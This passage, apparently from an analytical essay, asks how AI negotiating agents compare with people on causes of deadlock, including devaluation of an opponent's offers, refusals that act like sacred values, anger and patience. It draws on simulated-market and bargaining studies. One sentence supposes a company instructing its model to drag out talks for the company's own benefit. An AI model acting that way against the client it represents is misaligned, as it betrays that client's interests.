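A clean test would show a model the same proposal several times and change only its author, as the Cold War survey did with the arms plan. The nearest evidence comes from Oh and colleagues' simulated markets, one of which gave the seller a bad reputation. With a single product for sale, all five models closed fewer deals in that market than in one where the same kind of deception was possible but the seller had no bad reputation. The deal rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini. With several products, it fell for three models and rose slightly for two.

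The markets also differed in what was for sale, and a buyer has good reason to be wary of a seller with a bad reputation. To separate prejudice from that caution, an experiment would have to state exactly what the proposal pays. If a model still rated the same proposal lower when it came from the opponent than when it came from a mediator, it would be devaluing the proposal as people do. The experiment should test both a model that represents a client and one that doesn't, since the second has no opponent to distrust.

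### Sacred values (untested)

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, however much the user offers. These refusals resemble sacred values because no payment is supposed to buy an exception, but they limit what the model will do rather than what a party will give up. A model selling a forest for a tribe has no trained refusal that protects the trees, so it would hold out only if the tribe told it to, and the sacred value would then be the tribe's. A trained refusal could still block some deals, for example if the other side insisted on a clause that required the model to help hide a defect from later buyers.

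The surveys in the West Bank and Gaza suggest a way to compare models with people. Money made absolutists angrier, and a symbolic concession from the other side calmed them. A researcher could take a term that a model refuses and add a large payment in one version and an apology in another. If neither changed how often the model refused, the refusal would be acting as a fixed rule. If the model refused more often with the payment and less often with the apology, it would be behaving much more like the settlers and refugees.

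### Anger (partly tested)

Zhang and colleagues' program chose its price first, and a separate model then put the offer into words, in a warm or hostile tone that never changed the price. In some games the tone reflected how tough the program was, so a negotiator who read it well should have earned more. All 13 models earned less in those games than in games where the tone revealed little. They lost between $18 and $126 on the car's $2,000 price range, and for nine of them the loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic. The loss shrank for all 11 models retested with real product prices from Amazon, which gave the models a firmer reference point.

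These results concern prices and don't show that hostile words make models walk away. Asking a model to be aggressive may not achieve much. In Anthropic's market, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher, and no significant effect remained after controlling for asking price. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Earlier studies that Shah and colleagues cite did find effects. In one, behavioural cues raised a model's payoff by up to 20%. In another, agents that seemed warm reached agreement more often, though they may simply have conceded more.

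People in the ultimatum game reject small shares out of anger. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs*, ran 2,700 such games over $10 with six models, which they told to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair players always agreed, and two greedy ones agreed 94% of the time. But greed is different from anger, and the players had up to five rounds, so they could reject an early offer without losing money, as an ordinary bargaining move. A closer test would allow only one offer and send the same $2 share with a polite message in some games and an insulting one in others.

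### What depends on being human

Some human causes of impasse depend on circumstances that a model doesn't share. A striker who wants to punish an employer feels insulted and gives up wages to do it. A model trained on many accounts of such refusals could imitate them, but it has no wages to lose, and no one has shown that it gets satisfaction from punishing anyone. A lawyer who is paid by the hour, or who receives a third of the award, may want to continue when the client would rather stop. A model earns no fee, but a company that sold it could instruct it to prolong talks for the company's own benefit.

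Other human obstacles to agreement return when people join the process. The agents in Anthropic's market needed nobody's approval. If a manager must approve each deal, the model is in the position of Ashenfelter and Johnson's union leader, because it has learned during the talks what the other side will pay and the manager has not.

Instructions can also give a model traits that people find hard to change, such as patience. A union with empty strike funds cannot decide to be patient, but a company in a hurry can tell its model to bargain as if it had plenty of time. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the level of patience in each side's instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. Clients' own habits carry over to their models too. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote the instructions for their agents, and the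 results varied more than when people bargained for themselves.

A model can therefore fail to agree for human reasons that come only from the person it represents. In the $100,000 lawsuit, the plaintiff put the chance of winning at 80% and the defendant put it at 40%, so no settlement was acceptable to both. If each side gives a model their limit and both models keep to those limits, the models will also fail to settle, however calmly and accurately they bargain.
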